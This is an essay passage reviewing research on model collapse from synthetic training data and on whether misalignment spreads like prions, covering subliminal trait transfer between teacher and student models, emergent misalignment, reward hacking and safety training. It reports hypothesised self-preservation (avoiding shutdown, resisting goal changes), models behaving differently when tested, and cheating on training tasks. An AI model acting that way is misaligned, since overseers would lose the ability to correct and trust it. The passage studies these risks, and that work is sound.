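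In another version, every model also trained on the original photographs, and the same faults appeared more slowly. In the third version, each generation received some new real data, and with enough of it, quality and variety did not decline. A modest amount of synthetic data even helped in the team's simulations, but amounts above a threshold did harm.

### What happens when developers keep the real data

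Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned how realistic the harshest loop is, in which each model's output replaces the earlier data, since developers rarely throw away old data. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set for the next. Later models wrote increasingly garbled text when the new stories replaced the old ones, but the error stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories, so the experiment tested the effect of keeping the original data, not of keeping human writing.

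The results for images were less reassuring. A model that generated faces still got worse when the researchers kept the old data, though much more slowly than without it, and it seemed to stop drawing details such as glasses.

The team also analysed a simple statistical model that fits a linear relationship to noisy data. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds as much error as the first, so the total after *n* generations is *n* times the original. If the data accumulate, the new data in generation *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total and add at most 1/*i*² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's:

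| Generations | New data replace old | New data replace old, but each dataset is larger than the last | New data join all the old data (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

More data therefore slows the decline, but in this model only keeping the original data puts a ceiling on it.

The two teams disagreed partly because they defined "model collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In the MAD experiment that kept the original photographs, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's team counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser's team used the term only for error that grows without limit, and cited the graph of this experiment as evidence that keeping data prevents collapse. *Position* shares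 two authors with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so it is not a neutral source, but it is right that the graph shows collapse under the first definition and not under the second. A doubled error would still matter to users, even if it never grew further.

Synthetic data can also improve a model. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models at Meta for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. When data was plentiful, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on textbooks that a model had written from scratch gave notably worse results.

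*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text that other models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One scored 11 to 17 percentage points higher than two models of the same design, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational documents. The synthetic text included worked reasoning and answers modelled on those of a more advanced system, so the gain did not come simply from recycling text. The model did worse on questions that needed broad knowledge of the web.

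Both of these studies cover a single generation, and theorists still warn about what could happen in later ones. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model improving. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that a small proportion can cause collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that repeated training stays stable if the ratio of human to synthetic data is above a threshold.

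These results are compatible with the encouraging experiments. A model can stop improving without getting worse, and a proof that a small amount of model output can do harm does not show that it usually will. Recycling model output looks manageable for developers who keep their human data and check what they add. The evidence is weakest on rare cases, which can disappear from a model's output while its average scores stay high.

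### How far the cattle comparison holds

British cattle feed and self-consuming AI training are both loops in which a product returns as an ingredient, and in both the amount that returns matters. But BSE also needed an infectious agent. Feeding cows the remains of healthy cows would not spread the disease, except in the very rare case that a prion arose spontaneously. A model trained on another model's output loses some information even when the first model is good, because any finite sample leaves things out.

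The remedies differ for the same reason. Mixing clean feed into contaminated feed did not make it safe, because a cow could catch BSE from a tiny dose and the prions then multiplied inside her. Mixing real data into synthetic data does help, because it dilutes the errors and restores what earlier models lost. By Bartha's test, the comparison fails as a prediction of disaster, because AI training has no equivalent of an infectious agent that multiplies from a tiny dose.

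Another difference is how soon a problem can be detected. An infected cow looked healthy for about five years, whereas a developer can test each new model against real data straight away. The comparison works better as advice to keep track of what goes into the training data. British officials could not tell which batches of feed carried BSE, and a developer who doesn't know which training data are synthetic cannot control the proportion.

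### Misalignment as a prion

A more ambitious comparison likens misalignment to prions. Hospital sterilisation worked on every microbe doctors knew about, but it failed on prions because they are not microbes. The argument is that AI developers similarly look for faults in particular places, such as a badly chosen goal or harmful examples in the training data, when the worst danger may lie in how a capable system works as a whole.

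The main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources, avoid being switched off and prevent anyone from changing its goal. Nobody would have to teach a model to do this, so removing bad examples from the training data would not prevent it. Safety training might correct the model's visible misbehaviour without removing the underlying tendency. A new model trained on that model's output might then acquire the tendency too.

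Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a related argument without the comparison to biology. They warn that AI agents acting without checks could lead to an irreversible loss of human control, and argue that such risks arise from current training methods. Their argument leaves more room for a remedy than one based on a mathematical property of all capable systems, because developers can change training methods.

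Prions are a poor example of a danger that can't be located. They consist of one known protein, and in inherited cases a doctor can find the cause in the patient's DNA. Strong alkali and bleach inactivate them. Hospitals infected patients because nobody had tested the usual sterilization methods against prions.

The argument may still be right about AI, but its claims about AI need their own evidence. Researchers have now tested some of those claims.

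### Can a trait pass through data that show no sign of it?

In subliminal learning, a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output doesn't mention that trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. A "student" model trains on the remaining answers without seeing the instruction, and often comes to prefer owls.

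Teacher models can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless ones, such as a fondness for owls. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made teacher models misaligned by training them on bad advice, then had them teach students using harmless prompts. The students became misaligned too, even when they wrote all the training text themselves and the teacher only scored it.

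The effect is strongest when teacher and student started as the same model, and there is a mathematical reason for this. Let θ be the list of internal numbers in the original model, and let the teacher differ from it by a small change Δ. The teacher's outputs then differ by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* records how sensitive each output is to each internal number. Suppose a student starts at θ and takes one small step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. It moves by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and the overlap between that movement and the teacher's change is

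Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so the student does not move away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. If the student started from different numbers than the teacher, it has a different *J* and the guarantee does not hold.

Without the guarantee, the effect becomes much weaker but does not vanish. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models on number lists. They counted the runs in which a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did:

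| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every comparison | Typical rise in preference in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting numbers, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting numbers, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting numbers and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

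Every row except the last comes from one family of models, Pythia. The percentages also depend on which training settings the researchers tried, so they do not show how often transfer would happen in ordinary use.

This pattern is the closest match between AI training and prion disease. The species barrier also weakens transmission without always stopping it. The causes are unrelated, so the resemblance cannot be used to predict how strong the barrier between two particular models will be. But it does suggest taking extra care when a model learns from a closely related one.

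Researchers have disagreed about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that it depends on LoRA, a training method that needs less computation because it leaves a model's original numbers unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect disappeared in their experiments when they retrained the whole model. Five months later, Feng and colleagues overturned part of that conclusion. They tuned the training settings separately for each version and found that full retraining could also pass on the trait, but only with far more data. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher model that loved cats, a fully retrained student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a student that used the smallest LoRA. Tang and colleagues also found that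 full retraining could pass on traits.

A student model sometimes picks up a subject from its teacher without the teacher's attitude towards it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, compared students of a cat-loving teacher with students of a cat-hating one. When asked which animal they loved, the two groups named a cat in 42 and 39 per cent of answers respectively, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. Both groups had apparently learned to think of cats, regardless of the teacher's attitude. With the colour crimson, though, the students did pick up the teacher's attitude. Even so simple an attitude does not always transfer, which is relevant to the fear that complex goals will spread this way.

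The training data can carry detectable traces of the teacher's preference, so "no sign of it" is also too strong. Tang and colleagues generated random lists of numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. In Pythia models, these lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect. A reader would see nothing odd in them, but a statistician might if they compared the frequencies with the original model's. In a variant that used ordinary prose, students acquired the teacher's preference even after an AI judge removed every answer that seemed to hint at it. Feng and colleagues note, however, that later investigators found traces that people and AI judges could often spot.

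The prion argument is therefore right that filtering the training data is not enough, but wrong that the data hardly matter. Askin and colleagues found that the choice of data controlled how much misalignment a student model inherited from the same teacher model. In all these experiments, researchers chose the trait and put it into the teacher, so the results show how a trait can spread but are not evidence that self-preservation appears by itself in capable models.

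### Is the danger in no identifiable part?

A model that learns one narrow bad habit can become misaligned much more broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. Askin and colleagues describe a model trained only on insecure code that went on to endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. This seems to support the prion argument, because the damage spreads far beyond the examples that caused it.

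But researchers have found parts of the model that help cause the misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns, or features. Strengthening certain features in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made it misaligned, and weakening the same features in misaligned versions reduced the misalignment. This is evidence that the features contribute to misalignment as well as correlate with it. Changes in one feature, labelled "toxic persona", perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the cases the researchers examined.

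The features do not fully explain the misaligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment in which removing such a pattern from a larger model cut misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent. In another experiment, researchers pushed a model away from the pattern during training, and misaligned answers rose from about 24 to 51 per cent, whereas a random push of the same size reduced them. That result comes from one training run per condition and may not hold up, but it is a reason not to assume that suppressing a known feature is always safe.

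Subliminal traits can also be detected inside a model. Amjith and colleagues compared student models' internal numbers before and after training and translated the changes into words. The method identified the trait of nearly every student, across 35 animals, colours, patterns, art styles and objects. It needs the original model for comparison, and a favourite animal is much easier to name in a word than a tendency to deceive. Still, these traits were not an uninspectable property of the whole system.

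Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal makes it useful to avoid being switched off. Even if that is true, a model can act on it only if something inside the model represents the threat and influences what it does, so instrumental convergence does not imply that the cause would be undetectable. Finding it might be extremely hard, because it could involve many parts of the model at once. That would be a reason to improve the tools for inspecting models, which have so far found more than the prion argument would lead one to expect.

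### Does safety training leave problems behind?

Further training can reverse emergent misalignment, at least by the available measures. Askin and colleagues retrained their misaligned models on good answers to one kind of request on one subject. In most cases, misaligned answers fell almost to zero, even on unrelated subjects. So comparing safety training to an autoclave that barely affects prions does not fit here.

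How much "almost zero" means depends on the test, as it did with contaminated steel wires. Askin and colleagues used 240 varied prompts. Even if a model gives no misaligned answers to them, its true rate on similar prompts could be as high as 1.2 per cent, and the test reveals little about prompts of a different kind. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, researchers have also made a realigned model misaligned again. That does not prove that a trace of the earlier misalignment remained, because the original model could become misaligned too. Researchers would have to test whether the realigned model becomes misaligned more easily than a model that never was.

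A test can also miss a trait that shows clearly under other conditions. Nief and colleagues trained a student model to favour wolves while it saw a standard opening instruction. It mentioned wolves in half of its answers about animals when given that instruction, but in only about 13 per cent without it. Feng and colleagues found that many student models gave an irrelevant reply when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, yet kept mentioning the favoured animal in answers to everyday questions. They recommend using both kinds of question, since direct ones alone can miss most of the effect. Nobody had trained these models to hide anything, and a model that recognised tests and behaved differently in them, as Anthropic has warned that models may do, would be even harder to assess.

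Removing known faults from the training data has a similar weakness. Askin and colleagues cite research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. Researchers using a realistic training system filtered out the episodes where the model cheated, but a model trained on the rest still became misaligned. Counting the cheating episodes left in the data would not have revealed the problem.

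The best evidence for the prion argument comes from a safeguard that backfired. Developers can penalise a model during training for moving too far from its original state. Researchers have used such penalties to confine an unwanted behaviour to the subject in which the model learned it, and have proposed them as a defence against emergent misalignment. Feng and colleagues expected the penalties to limit subliminal learning as well, but student models that had barely picked up the teacher's preference without a penalty acquired it strongly with one.

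Hospitals had a similar problem when they relied on formaldehyde against prions. Formaldehyde and the training penalty had both worked on familiar problems, but that record did not show how they would perform on a new one. The failure was also easy to miss, because an electrode treated with formaldehyde looked as clean as any other, and a model trained with a penalty looks well behaved until someone tests it for the particular trait it has picked up.
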